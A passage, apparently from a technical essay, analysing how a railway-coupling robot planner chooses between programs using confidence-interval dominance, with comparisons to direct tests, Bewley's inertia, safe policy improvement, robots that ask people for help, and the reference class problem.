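With equal samples and a given observed difference, the robot needs twice as many tries to separate the intervals as to reach significance at the 5% level. This is because the standard error of a difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, and (2.77/1.96)² is 2. Requiring separate intervals lowers the maximum risk of a wrong verdict from 2.5% to 0.28%. A designer who wanted that much caution could get the same verdicts from a direct test at the 0.56% level. But a designer who sets α to 0.05 and compares intervals gets a much stricter standard without having chosen it, and how strict it is varies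 with the sample sizes.

The most direct remedy is to compute a confidence interval for the difference itself. For large samples, its ends are

(p̂₂ − p̂₁) ± z√(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂),

where p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed rates. For 50 and 65 successes in 100 tries, this gives 0.15 ± 0.135, or 0.015 to 0.285. The whole interval is above zero, so the second program wins. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this rule to language models. It calls the order of two models resolved if the interval for their difference lies wholly on one side of zero, and unresolved if the interval contains zero. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) likewise recommends a direct test of two proportions over a check for overlap.

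A comparison of differences can also use paired trials. If the robot runs both programs on the same pairs of cars, an awkward coupler lowers both success rates, and subtracting one result from the other largely cancels its effect. Comparing separate intervals does not cancel this shared effect. Neuhof and Benjamini use paired tests for the same reason, since every model in their study answered the same questions.

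Testing every pair takes more computation than interval dominance, because ten programs have 45 pairs but only ten intervals. The robot must also correct for the number of comparisons. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with α divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

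*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses Tukey's procedure, which gives simultaneous confidence intervals for all pairwise differences at level 1 − α. For ten actions with equal and large samples, Tukey's procedure separates two actions when their estimates differ by about 3.16 standard errors of the difference. Bonferroni intervals for the individual actions overlap until the estimates differ by about 3.97 of these standard errors.

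Another remedy is to keep the separate intervals but narrow them to a confidence level of about 83.4%. Each interval then extends 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the samples are large and equal in size, two such intervals stop overlapping exactly when the direct test reaches the 5% level.

MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, used simulation to check whether comparing 84% intervals also works when the intervals are lopsided, as they are when ecologists estimate animal densities. They drew pairs of samples from 48 skewed populations, 10,000 times for each. When both samples came from the same population, the 84% intervals overlapped about 95% of the time in almost every case, as a 5% test requires. In a typical case, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. They made a small error in their instructions for users,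 which say to multiply the standard error by 1.372. That gives an 83% interval, while an 84% interval needs 1.405.

In the example, the 84% Wilson intervals run from 0.430 to 0.570 and from 0.581 to 0.714. They no longer overlap, which agrees with the direct test.

This shortcut works better for a chart of groups with similar standard errors than for the robot. With 1,000 tries of Old and 100 of New, two equally good programs would show a gap 5% of the time if the robot used intervals of about 88%. With 84% intervals, they would show a gap 7.8% of the time, or 16% if Old's success probability were known exactly. With three or more programs and unequal numbers of tries, no single level is right for every pair, so an interval for each difference is better if the robot can easily compute it.

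### Ignorance and near-equality

Two intervals can overlap because the robot has too little data or because the programs succeed about equally often. New's interval after one success in two tries, 0.013 to 0.987, overlaps Old's because the robot has almost no data on New. Now suppose the programmer revises Old, and the revised program succeeds in 510 of 1,000 tries. Its interval, 0.479 to 0.541, also overlaps Old's, but here the robot has a good deal of data on both programs, and the data show that their success rates are close.

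Martin and Allen's planner treats both cases alike. More tries of New would probably settle the first case fairly soon. In the second case, if the revision is truly one percentage point better, the robot would need about 38,000 tries of each program for an even chance of separating the 95% intervals.

In Mathieu's sequential test, the user first chooses a margin, Δ, below which a difference does not matter. The test accepts that two actions are equal only if their intervals overlap and the span from the lowest end to the highest is no wider than Δ. If the intervals overlap but the span is wider, the test requires more data.

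If both intervals contain the true success probabilities of their actions, those probabilities lie within a span of Δ. The test can therefore accept equality for two actions whose success probabilities differ by more than Δ only if at least one interval misses its true value, which happens with probability at most 2α.

For Old and its revision, the span runs from 0.469 to 0.541, a width of 0.072. If differences of less than ten percentage points do not matter to the programmer, the robot can treat the two programs as practically equal. For Old and New after two tries, the width is 0.974, which is wider than any useful margin, so the robot cannot treat them as practically equal.

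In Mathieu's simulations, the width condition prevented most false declarations of equality. With success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and an α of 0.1, a rule that treated every overlap as equality after 1,000 trials of each action wrongly declared them equal 14.9% of the time. The sequential test did so 0.14% of the time and used about 2,100 trials in total on average. When both probabilities were 0.5, it needed about 3,100 trials on average, so showing that two actions are nearly equal took more trials than detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

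An interval for the difference can also show near-equality, and again it needs less data than comparing the two separate intervals. For Old and its revision, it runs from −0.034 to 0.054, so the robot could call them practically equal even with a margin of six percentage points.

With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini rank one model above another only if the evidence shows a difference larger than a margin, which they set at two percentage points in their example. Two models that fail this test are not necessarily equal, because the sample may have been too small.

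### A chain of overlaps

Near-equality can also mislead a robot when it compares programs in sequence. Suppose a programmer writes three versions of a coupling program, and the robot's intervals for them are

- version 1: [0.5, 0.8]
- version 2: [0.35, 0.6]
- version 3: [0.2, 0.4]

Version 2's interval overlaps both of the others, but version 1 beats version 3, so "overlaps with" is not transitive.

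Rising (2021), in *Uncertainty in Ranking*, shows what can still be concluded from three intervals arranged in the same way. If every interval contains its true value, version 1 is better than version 3, but version 2 may be the best, the worst or in between. Three of the six possible rankings remain, and Rising uses this share, one half, to measure how uncertain the ranking is. The true ranking is among the remaining ones with a probability of at least 1 − α if the probability that all the intervals contain their true values is at least 1 − α. This joint coverage needs a correction such as Bonferroni's.

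Because overlap is not transitive, a robot that prefers newer programs can end up with one that is clearly worse than the one it started with. Suppose it adopts each new version unless that version is clearly worse than the current one. If the intervals of versions 1 and 2 overlap, and those of versions 2 and 3 do too, the robot will move from version 1 to version 2 and then to version 3, even if version 3's interval lies entirely below version 1's. To prevent this, the robot has to compare each new version with all the earlier ones, including those it no longer runs.

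## Falling back on advice when the intervals overlap

When the intervals of Old and New overlap, Martin and Allen's robot uses a second rule, which treats New as the best program. This rule follows the programmer's recommendation, since the programmer presumably wrote New expecting it to couple cars better than Old.

The planner follows the advice only while the intervals overlap. Once they separate, in either direction, the planner chooses by interval dominance. It never has to weigh the programmer's advice against its own statistics, and nobody has to convert the advice into a number of imaginary successes, as a starting guess would require.

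Taken together, the two rules tell the robot to run New unless

L(Old) > U(New).

This differs slightly from what Martin and Allen say they want. They write that the planner will stop using New if it gets clear information that New "does not result in improved performance", but under their rule it stops only if New is clearly worse. If New is exactly as good as Old, the robot keeps running New, which matters if New is slower or wears out the couplers.

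The printed rule also fails when there is a third program, because it covers only Old and New. If the intervals for Old and New overlap and the third program's interval lies above both, interval dominance selects the third program, but the advice rule selects New. The simplest fix is to apply advice only to undominated actions, so that it never leads to choosing a dominated one.

Martin and Allen suggest other fallbacks for when the statistics cannot settle the later steps of a plan. The planner can wait for more information. It can also hand an unfinished plan to the module that carries out actions, in the hope that more information will be available when it has to plan again. If it has no heuristic and no relevant knowledge, it can assume that the steps are independent, meaning that one step does not change the next one's chance of success. Martin and Allen admit that this assumption may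 be false, but they expect the planner's statistics to show if a plan rarely works. Waiting helps only if information arrives without the robot doing anything, so it does not help in the choice between Old and New, where the robot learns about New only by running it.

### How experience takes over

After one success in two tries, New's interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so the robot follows the advice and runs New. From then on only New's record grows, and Old's interval stays at 0.469 to 0.531. The earlier examples, with 70 and 30 successes in 100 tries, separate the intervals, but less lopsided records would too. With Wilson intervals, the robot chooses New if it has 63 or more successes in 100 tries and Old if New has 37 or fewer. From 38 to 62, the intervals overlap and the robot still follows the advice.

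A short run of results can be enough to separate the intervals. Martin and Allen calculate that seven more successes in a row, making eight in nine tries, put New's interval above Old's. They say it takes eight more failures to put New's interval below Old's, but by their own intervals seven are enough. They probably counted the failure in the first two tries as one of the eight.

The counts need recomputing because of the error in their exact intervals.

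| New's record | Interval as printed (5% at each end) | 95% interval (2.5% at each end) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.529 to 0.994, overlap | 0.473 to 0.997, overlap |
| 8 of 9 | 0.571 to 0.994, New wins | 0.518 to 0.997, overlap |
| 9 of 10 | 0.606 to 0.995, New wins | 0.555 to 0.997, New wins |
| 1 of 8 | 0.006 to 0.471, overlap | 0.003 to 0.527, overlap |
| 1 of 9 | 0.006 to 0.429, Old wins | 0.003 to 0.482, overlap |
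| 1 of 10 | 0.005 to 0.394, Old wins | 0.003 to 0.445, Old wins |

With true 95% intervals, it takes either nine successes or one success in ten tries, which means eight more results of the same kind in a row. So Martin and Allen's figure of eight failures happens to be correct for 95% intervals.

Only the failures change what the robot does. When New's interval rises above Old's, the robot keeps running New, but now based on its own evidence.

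A designer who chooses α also decides how much contrary evidence the robot needs before it abandons its programmer's advice. With 99% intervals for both programs, the robot would drop New only after eleven more failures in a row, instead of eight.

The advice solves the problem of the single unlucky trial. If New succeeds in 70% of tries and the robot follows the advice rule from the start, the robot will stop choosing New after six straight failures at the earliest, which have a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Longer sequences, such as one success in ten tries, bring the total probability of dropping New to just under 0.1%, compared with at least 30% for a robot that follows observed success rates.

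### What bad advice costs

Suppose the programmer is wrong and New is worse than Old, which really does succeed half the time. The robot drops New when the upper end of New's interval falls below 0.4691, the lower end of Old's. If New's observed rate equals its true success probability, p, the Wilson formula puts this at about

n = 0.957 / (0.4691 − p)²

tries. Each try of New costs the robot 0.5 − p couplings on average compared with running Old.

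| New's success probability | Tries before the robot drops New | Couplings lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 2,600 | 130 |
| 0.46 | 11,600 | 465 |
| 0.47 | no limit | 3 in every 100 tries |

Slightly bad advice does more harm in total than very bad advice, because the robot follows it for much longer before seeing enough failures to tell that it is bad.

The numbers of tries are only typical values. If New's success probability is 0.45 and the robot compares the intervals only once, it has about a 23% chance of dropping New if it compares them after 1,000 tries, 50% after 2,600 and 77% after 5,000. A robot that compares them after every try will often drop New sooner, because a chance run of failures can briefly push New's interval below Old's.

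The last row of the table differs because New's success probability, 0.47, lies inside Old's interval, which no longer shrinks because the robot has stopped running Old. As the robot runs New more often, New's interval closes in on 0.47 and keeps overlapping Old's. The robot therefore keeps choosing New unless an early run of bad luck removes it. The loss on each try is small here, but it can be larger if Old's 1,000 runs were unlucky. If Old's true success probability is 0.53, near the top of its interval, the robot loses six couplings in every 100 tries without ever detecting the loss.

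Lock-in can also keep the robot from using a good program. If the robot drops New after one success in ten tries, New's interval stays at 0.003 to 0.445. The robot will run New again only if Old's results worsen until the intervals overlap and the advice applies again. In both cases the robot lacks evidence about the program it has stopped running, and only deliberate trials of that program would supply it.

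The opposite default is to keep Old unless New clearly beats it. If New succeeds once in two tries, a robot with this default will never try it again. Old's interval gets narrower with every run, but New's stays at 0.013 to 0.987, so the two always overlap. If New's true success rate is 70%, the robot loses 20 couplings in every 100 tries. After 650 tries it has lost 130, as many as the advice rule loses in total when New's success probability is 0.45, and it continues to lose more.

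For coupling railway cars, then, trying the new program seems the better default, as long as a failed attempt wastes little more than time. Keeping Old makes more sense if a single failure could wreck a car, or if we can gather evidence about New elsewhere, such as on a test track.

### Bewley's inertia

Economists have a theory of the second default. Truman Bewley built it on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the usual assumption that an agent can rank any two options. To settle the choices this leaves open, Bewley adds an "inertia assumption" that the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), states the assumption more precisely, in three forms, and defends inertia as rational.

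What it takes to prefer an alternative depends on the agent's credal set, the set of probability distributions that its information leaves open. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) gives the condition for an agent of Bewley's kind. The agent ranks option f at least as high as option g if

min over p in the credal set of { E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)] } ≥ 0,

where E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the distribution p. In other words, f must do at least as well as g under every distribution that the agent considers possible.

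*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) describes a more conservative agent, who gives up g for f only if

min E_p[u(f)] > max E_p[u(g)],

with the minimum and the maximum each taken separately over the credal set. This is interval dominance combined with inertia.

The two conditions can disagree when something unknown affects both options. Suppose the robot does not know whether the couplers are dry or greasy. Old succeeds in 60% of tries if they are dry and 40% if they are greasy, while New succeeds in 65% and 45%. Old's range of 40% to 60% overlaps New's range of 45% to 65%, so the more conservative agent keeps Old. Bewley's agent switches because New is five percentage points better in either case. But if the two success probabilities can vary independently, as they can when the robot knows each program only from separate trials, the smallest possible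 difference between New's probability and Old's is L(New) − U(Old). The two conditions then agree except when the intervals just touch.

Like inertia, Martin and Allen's advice rule keeps one option until another clearly beats it. After 1,000 runs, inertia would keep Old, the natural status quo, whereas the advice rule would keep a program that the robot has hardly tried. Inertia suits an agent that wants to avoid changes it cannot justify, but if the agent also needs to learn, the advice rule suits it better.

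Bewley (1988), in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, also draws a connection with confidence intervals, arguing that some standard uses of classical statistics are "Knightian in spirit". On this reading, a significance test checks whether it is rational to act as if the null hypothesis were true. Bewley adds that it would be interesting to know how much aversion to uncertainty the usual 5% level implies. The same question applies to the robot, whose α is normally set by convention rather than derived from the loss caused by a failed coupling.

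### Keeping a baseline until the evidence favours a change

Machine learning has its own version of inertia, called safe policy improvement. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the baseline is the policy already in use. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the aim as

Pr(V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ) > 1 − δ,

where V is a policy's performance, ζ is the loss that the user will accept, and δ is the tolerated risk of a larger one.

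One way to meet this aim is to compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement and switch only if the bound is above zero. Thomas and colleagues developed this approach in 2015 under the name high-confidence policy improvement. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, refine it for decisions such as which patients should receive a treatment. Their algorithm learns a policy that may abstain for some patients, and the baseline then decides for those patients. A bonus for abstaining controls how often the policy does so. The algorithm tries five sizes of bonus, from 0 to 0.20, and tests each resulting policy on data that it did not use for learning. It adopts the first one for which

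estimated improvement − z × (standard error) > 0.

Because there are five candidates, each test has a risk of 1% instead of 5%, which raises z from 1.64 to 2.33.

Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of the 2015 approach and with a simpler method that tests a single policy chosen for its estimated performance. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, their method kept its error rate at or below the 5% target. With 500 observations or fewer, the simpler method did better, perhaps partly because it does not have to divide the 5% among five tests. With 1,000 or more, their method found an improvement more often than the others and gained more when it did.

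These tests need less data than the railway robot's comparison because they use one interval for the difference instead of two separate intervals. They also draw on records in which both actions occur. Sawarni and colleagues assume that every kind of patient had some minimum chance of receiving the treatment and of not receiving it. Keeping the baseline therefore does not cut off evidence about the alternative the way keeping Old does for the robot. Without such records, the method would have the same problem.

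The same test now helps decide how many answers a language model should generate. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers and returns the one that scores highest. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates how much each N improves on a single answer, with lower bounds that hold for all candidate values of N at once. The method chooses the N with the highest lower bound, or a single answer if no bound is positive. Its guarantee against harm is asymptotic, so it becomes reliable only as the sample grows. With little data, the method may choose too small an N.

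A system that is updated repeatedly needs protection against errors accumulating over many tests. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) certifies updates to groups of cooperating AI agents with lower bounds on improvement, and allows round κ an error probability of δ/2^κ. With δ = 0.05, the first round gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. If every update has to show an improvement, the system is unlikely to get steadily worse through a series of updates whose intervals overlap. But later updates have to pass a much stricter test, with an allowed error of only about 0.005% by the tenth round. On the normal approximation, this raises z from 1.96 in the first round to about 3.9, so detecting an improvement of the same size takes about four times as much data.

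Another approach counts observations instead of computing a bound on the overall improvement. Laroche and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. As *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the user sets a minimum number of observations for each combination of situation and action. Below that number, the new policy must choose the action with the same probability as the baseline. It can shift the remaining probability to whichever action looks best among those with enough observations.

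Suppose the baseline runs New in 10% of attempts, the minimum is 50 tries, and New has been tried only twice. The improved policy then also runs New in 10% of attempts. If the robot keeps adding its results to the record, New will reach the minimum after about 480 more attempts. The robot can therefore avoid lock-in if the baseline sometimes runs New, but not if it always runs Old.

### Asking a person

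Martin and Allen's programmer gives advice once, before the robot has tried New. A robot can also ask for help whenever it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that lets robots that plan with a language model do this. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it should ask which one.

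The language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then gives its confidence in each. These confidences are unreliable, so KnowNo corrects them with conformal prediction, a method that sets a cut-off from past cases:

1. For each of N test scenarios with a known right answer, compute a score equal to one minus the model's confidence in that answer.
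2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as q. With 80 scenarios and a target of 85%, this is the 69th smallest.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.

The set of remaining options contains the right one with probability at least 1 − ε, if the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the test scenarios. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists KnowNo among the planning methods with formal guarantees.

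The remaining options are much like the undominated actions in interval dominance, since the robot acts when there is one and needs help when there are several. But the guarantee depends on the person knowing the right answer. Someone who asks for a bowl knows which bowl they mean, but the railway programmer does not know New's success probability and would only repeat the same guess if asked again. Asking a person therefore works better when the doubt is about what that person wants than when it is about which action will succeed.

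A stricter guarantee requires more questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, measured this with a small language model that plans movements in a simulated grid world. After ordinary training, it needed help on 3.7% of steps at a target of 85%, 7.2% at 90% and 12.7% at 95%. They then added a training penalty for leaving a wrong option alongside the right one. At the 95% target, this cut the share of steps with a question from 12.7% to 9.7%, and the share of tasks completed without help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Plans were correct in 98.7% of tasks with or without the penalty, well above the target, so the planner was probably still asking more often than it needed to.

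In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) distinguish two reasons for a robot to ask a person for help. Their robot simulates several possible movements, and a model that handles images and text judges which fit the instruction. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and it learns from the correction. Interval dominance has no "none of the above" option, so it can choose New over Old even if both programs nearly always fail.

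Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases, with a target of 85%, and tested it on 40. When the robot had to place a cup in one of two bins, a person intervened in 6% of steps with the new method. The figure was 10% when a human supervisor decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the corresponding figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it counts a whole question and answer as a single step.

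Help is worth asking for only if it is likely to improve the result. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained on this principle using 134 simulated missions. As it learned when to send an alert, it also learned to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's guidance would add. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot and checked the objects it detected as it explored an outdoor area in ten-minute sessions. With the learned policy, the robot sent an average of 10.7 alerts and explored 678 square metres. With fixed rules, such as sending an alert after more than 12 seconds of almost no movement, it sent 17 alerts and explored 596 square metres. Without alerts, it explored 569. The share of alerts that led to useful help was 63% with the learned policy and 47% with the fixed rules. Most of the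 participants were novices, so the result may not hold for experienced operators.

Martin and Allen's planner gives the programmer's advice the same weight however earlier advice turned out, but it could easily keep count. If nine of the programmer's last ten new programs had been better than the ones they replaced, the 95% interval for the probability that a new program is better would run from 0.555 to 0.997. The whole interval is above one half, so the robot would have evidence from its own records for trying the next one.

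## Choosing the conditions to count, and plans of several steps

So far the robot has counted every run of a program, so Old's interval of 0.469 to 0.531 comes from runs under very different conditions. The robot could instead count only the runs that resemble the one it is about to make, such as those in the same city or the same weather. Each choice of conditions would give a different success rate. If the robot required a perfect match, it would have no past runs to count.

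### Unlisted conditions and the reference class problem

Many planning programs rely on a list of an action's preconditions, the facts that must hold for it to succeed. But nobody can list them all, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. In a well-known example by John McCarthy, turning the key may fail to start a car because of a dead battery, a broken ignition, a potato in the tailpipe, or countless other causes. Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, suggest using the observed success rate instead of a complete list. If the car starts 95% of the time, the other 5% covers everything that can stop it, including causes nobody has thought of.

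In Tenenberg and Weber's example, a car starts in 95% to 97% of cases overall, but in at most 10% of cases with a potato in the tailpipe. Once the driver sees a potato there, the overall rate no longer applies. The reference class problem is to decide which set of past cases, or reference class, should supply the rate.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's answer, as Loui (2013) summarises it in *Computing Reference Classes*, was to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. This is easy to justify if the agent knows the rates. If the agent assigns the same probability to every case in a class, the class's rate gives the smallest average squared error. Using separate rates for two subclasses is therefore at least as accurate as using one rate for both. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, extends the argument to all proper scoring rules, a family of accuracy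 measures that includes squared error.

But narrow classes contain few cases, so the agent knows their rates less precisely. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) quotes John Venn, who wrote in the nineteenth century that we set very narrow classes aside for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason".

To settle the conflict, Kyburg's rule is to use the narrower class unless its interval contains the broader class's interval. In that case, the evidence about the narrower class is too weak to contradict the broader class's interval, so the agent uses the broader class. If the driver knew only that cars with potatoes in their tailpipes start between 10% and 98% of the time, the driver would keep using the general rate of 95% to 97%, which lies inside that interval. *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) adds that Kyburg recognised only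 two other grounds for preferring one statistic to another, taking account of known prior frequencies and drawing on more data.

The rule helps less when neither class contains the other. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes a man who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. Heart disease affects 9% of heavy smokers and 15% of people with high cholesterol, but no figures exist for people with both. Kyburg's system then gives an interval from 0 to 1. A version by Kyburg and Teng, which Wallmann describes, would give 9% to 15%. This narrower interval is more useful but hard to defend, because two risk factors together may well raise the risk above 15%.

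### The same-city and loaded-car conditions

Martin and Allen's planner uses interval dominance to choose its conditions as well as its actions. It computes a confidence interval for the probability of success under each set of conditions and chooses the set whose interval lies above the others.

For this step, the planner pools the tries of Old and New, which gives 501 successes in 1,002 tries and an interval of 0.469 to 0.531. The engine and both cars were in the same city in 800 of these tries, including all 501 successes, so the interval for same-city tries is 0.592 to 0.659. This interval lies above the first, so the planner adopts the same-city condition.

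Martin and Allen also print the same-city interval as 0.591 to 0.658. That is the interval 500 successes in 800 tries would give, so they probably left out New's one success when they calculated it. The discrepancy does not affect the planner's choices.

The planner then considers a narrower condition, that the first car is loaded and the second empty, with everything still in the same city. Of the 100 tries under this condition, 75 succeeded, which gives an interval of 0.657 to 0.825. This overlaps the same-city interval by about 0.002, so the planner ignores the load. Martin and Allen consider this relatively safe because such conditions seldom occur, but here the condition held in one in eight same-city tries.

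Kyburg's rule would use the loaded-car record, because the two intervals overlap without either containing the other. The table shows how the two methods differ for other numbers of successes in the 100 loaded tries, with the same-city total fixed at 501 of 800.

| Successes in 100 loaded tries | 95% interval | Record used by the planner | Record used under Kyburg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.219 to 0.396 | same city | loaded |
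| 68 | 0.583 to 0.763 | same city | same city |
| 69 | 0.594 to 0.772 | same city | loaded |
| 75 | 0.657 to 0.825 | same city | loaded |
| 76 | 0.668 to 0.833 | loaded | loaded |

The first row shows a serious fault in the planner's method. If only 30 of 100 loaded tries had succeeded, the planner would still ignore the load, because it looks for the highest interval. For the next loaded car, it would predict about a 63% chance of success, although its own record for such cars suggests 30%. Looking for the highest interval makes sense for conditions that the robot can bring about, such as being in the right city, but not for conditions that it has to accept.

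Kyburg's rule has a different weakness. When the number of successes goes from 68 to 69, the upper end of the interval that the robot uses jumps from 0.659 to 0.772. Wallmann criticises such jumps, and also objects that the rule ignores where most of an interval lies. In an example that Wallmann takes from Stone, a company fills urns with red and black balls, 51% of them red. For its Taiwan division, the share of red balls is between 1% and 52%. Kyburg's rule gives 51% for an urn from Taiwan, so someone offered a prize for guessing the colour of the next ball should say red. But nearly all of the Taiwan interval is below one half, which makes black look like the better guess.

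### Comparing a part with the whole

The planner compares the 100 loaded tries with all 800 same-city tries, which include them. The loaded tries raise the rate for the whole group, which makes their effect look smaller.

The remedy is to compare the loaded tries with the other 700. The other 700 had 426 successes, which gives an interval of 0.572 to 0.644. The loaded interval starts at 0.657, so the two do not overlap. With the same data and the same rule, the planner would have adopted the condition. A direct test of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.006.

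The problem is worse for common conditions, because they account for more of the total tries. Suppose a condition holds in 400 of 800 tries and the overall success rate is about 63%. The planner adopts the condition only if the success rate with it exceeds the rate without it by about 16 percentage points, whereas a direct test at the 5% level would detect a difference of about 7 points. The same-city condition passes the planner's strict comparison because its effect is very large. None of the 202 tries with the engine and cars in different cities succeeded.

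### Conditions that change which program is better

A condition can improve the choice between programs even if it affects them equally. Suppose the programmer tests New only in the same city, and it succeeds in 600 of 1,000 tries. Its interval, 0.569 to 0.630, lies above Old's interval for all tries, so interval dominance would favor New. But Old succeeds in about 63% of its same-city tries. Old looks worse only because its record includes tries that no program could have completed. Counting only same-city tries for both programs removes this unfairness.

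The planner can still miss the conditions that matter most for its choice. Suppose the robot has tried each program 100 times on straight track and 100 times on curves.

| | Straight track | Curves | All tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| New | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Both programs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 240 of 400 |

To find conditions, the planner uses the bottom row, where the success rate is 60% everywhere, so it ignores the shape of the track. The two programs then have identical records, and the robot follows the programmer's advice and always runs New. If half its work is on curves, it succeeds in 60% of tries, but it could have succeeded in 80% by running Old on straight track and New on curves. The data clearly support that policy, since on each kind of track the better program's interval is 0.711 to 0.867 and the other's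 is 0.309 to 0.498.

Martin and Allen concede the point in their conclusion and say that a better criterion would be how much information the conditions provide for choosing among actions.

Weber (1989), in *Statistical Inference and Causal Reasoning*, proposes a method that comes closer to this. It adds conditions one at a time, starting with the one that changes the prediction most in either direction. Each condition multiplies the current probability of success by

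P(condition | success) / P(condition),

where both probabilities take into account the conditions already counted. In Weber's example, a car has a 95% chance of starting when the driver turns the key. Cold weather multiplies this by 0.42, which gives about 40%, and a new battery then multiplies it by 2, which gives 80%. Damp weather would change the result by only about 5% once the cold is included, so the program can leave it out. Unlike Martin and Allen's planner, this method takes bad news into account.

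In the track example, the factor for curves is exactly 1 when the tries are pooled, because half the tries and half the successes were on curves. Weber's method would therefore miss this condition too, unless it treated the choice of program as a condition and counted that first. The factor for curves would then be 0.67 for Old and 1.33 for New.

A sample run of the program in Weber's thesis, *Principles and Algorithms for Causal Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1989), also shows this kind of dependence. An engine-block heater has almost no effect on the prediction at first, but it has a large effect once the program has counted the cold weather. A method that adds one condition at a time may stop before it finds such combinations. It also needs protection against small samples because, as Weber notes, the preference for specific classes assumes samples large enough to be reliable.

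### Plans of several steps

Some goals need more than one action. Martin and Allen suggest a rough test: the planner assumes a goal is of this kind if no single action makes it more likely than doing nothing. The planner then sets subgoals and chooses an action for each. Because one step can interfere with another, it judges each remaining action in the situation that the steps already chosen would produce. If the cars are in another city, the robot might plan to drive there and then choose a coupling program based on how well each has worked after such drives. If there are too few such tries, the robot can use a broader set, such as all tries made in the same city as the cars.

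Martin and Allen are indifferent to the order in which the planner chooses the steps. However, working backwards from the last step, a common shortcut for long plans, can fail under interval dominance.

The longer a plan is, the fewer past trials there are from which to estimate its chance of success. Suppose the robot has carried out 1,000 plans and chosen equally often among three programs at each step. About 37 of the plans began with any given series of three programs, and only about four with any given series of five. Even if all four succeeded, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.40 to 1. Martin and Allen stress that the obstacle is the small sample, not a low chance of success.

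A second difficulty is that the robot cannot be sure what the first step will achieve. Tenenberg (1990), in *Abandoning the Completeness Assumptions*, illustrates this with a standard puzzle in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The agent knows how often people survive a shot from a loaded gun, but it can apply this figure only if it is certain that the gun is still loaded and Fred is still alive when the shot is fired. It knows these things only with high probability, so Kyburg's theory gives no probability for Fred's survival. Tenenberg considers two solutions, which are to treat a high enough probability as certainty or to collect statistics on the whole sequence from loading to firing. The first can hide accumulating errors in a long plan, and the second is again limited by the shortage of data.

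The planner's last resort is to treat the steps as independent and multiply their success probabilities. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, this gives about 60%. Without assuming independence, the plan's true success probability could be anywhere from 50% (if no two steps ever fail in the same run) to 95% (if they all fail together).

The assumption can also lead the planner to the wrong plan. Suppose program A completes the first step in 90% of tries and program B in 80%. A leaves the engine in an awkward position, so the second step succeeds in 40% of tries after A, compared with 90% after B. If the robot has used A and B equally often, its overall success rate for the second step is about 64%. A planner that treats the steps as independent prefers A, because it predicts that the whole plan will succeed 57% of the time with A and 51% with B. In fact the plan succeeds 36% of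 the time with A and 72% with B.

Kyburg's system offers a safer way to use the same assumption. As Loui explains, it allows multiplied rates as a candidate, but direct evidence about the combination overrides them if the two disagree. Suppose the robot knows the single-step rates from very many tries and has completed the plan with A in 11 of 30 attempts. The interval for the whole plan is then 0.22 to 0.55, which excludes the predicted 0.57, so the robot should use the plan's own record for A instead of the multiplied rates.

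## Lowering the confidence level until one action wins

When the intervals overlap, Martin and Allen's robot uses its programmer's advice. Six years earlier, Loui and colleagues had proposed keeping interval dominance but lowering the confidence level to make the intervals narrower. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data, so two actions whose 95% intervals overlap may have separate 90% intervals. Lowering the confidence level also raises the risk that an interval misses the true value.

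### The procedure

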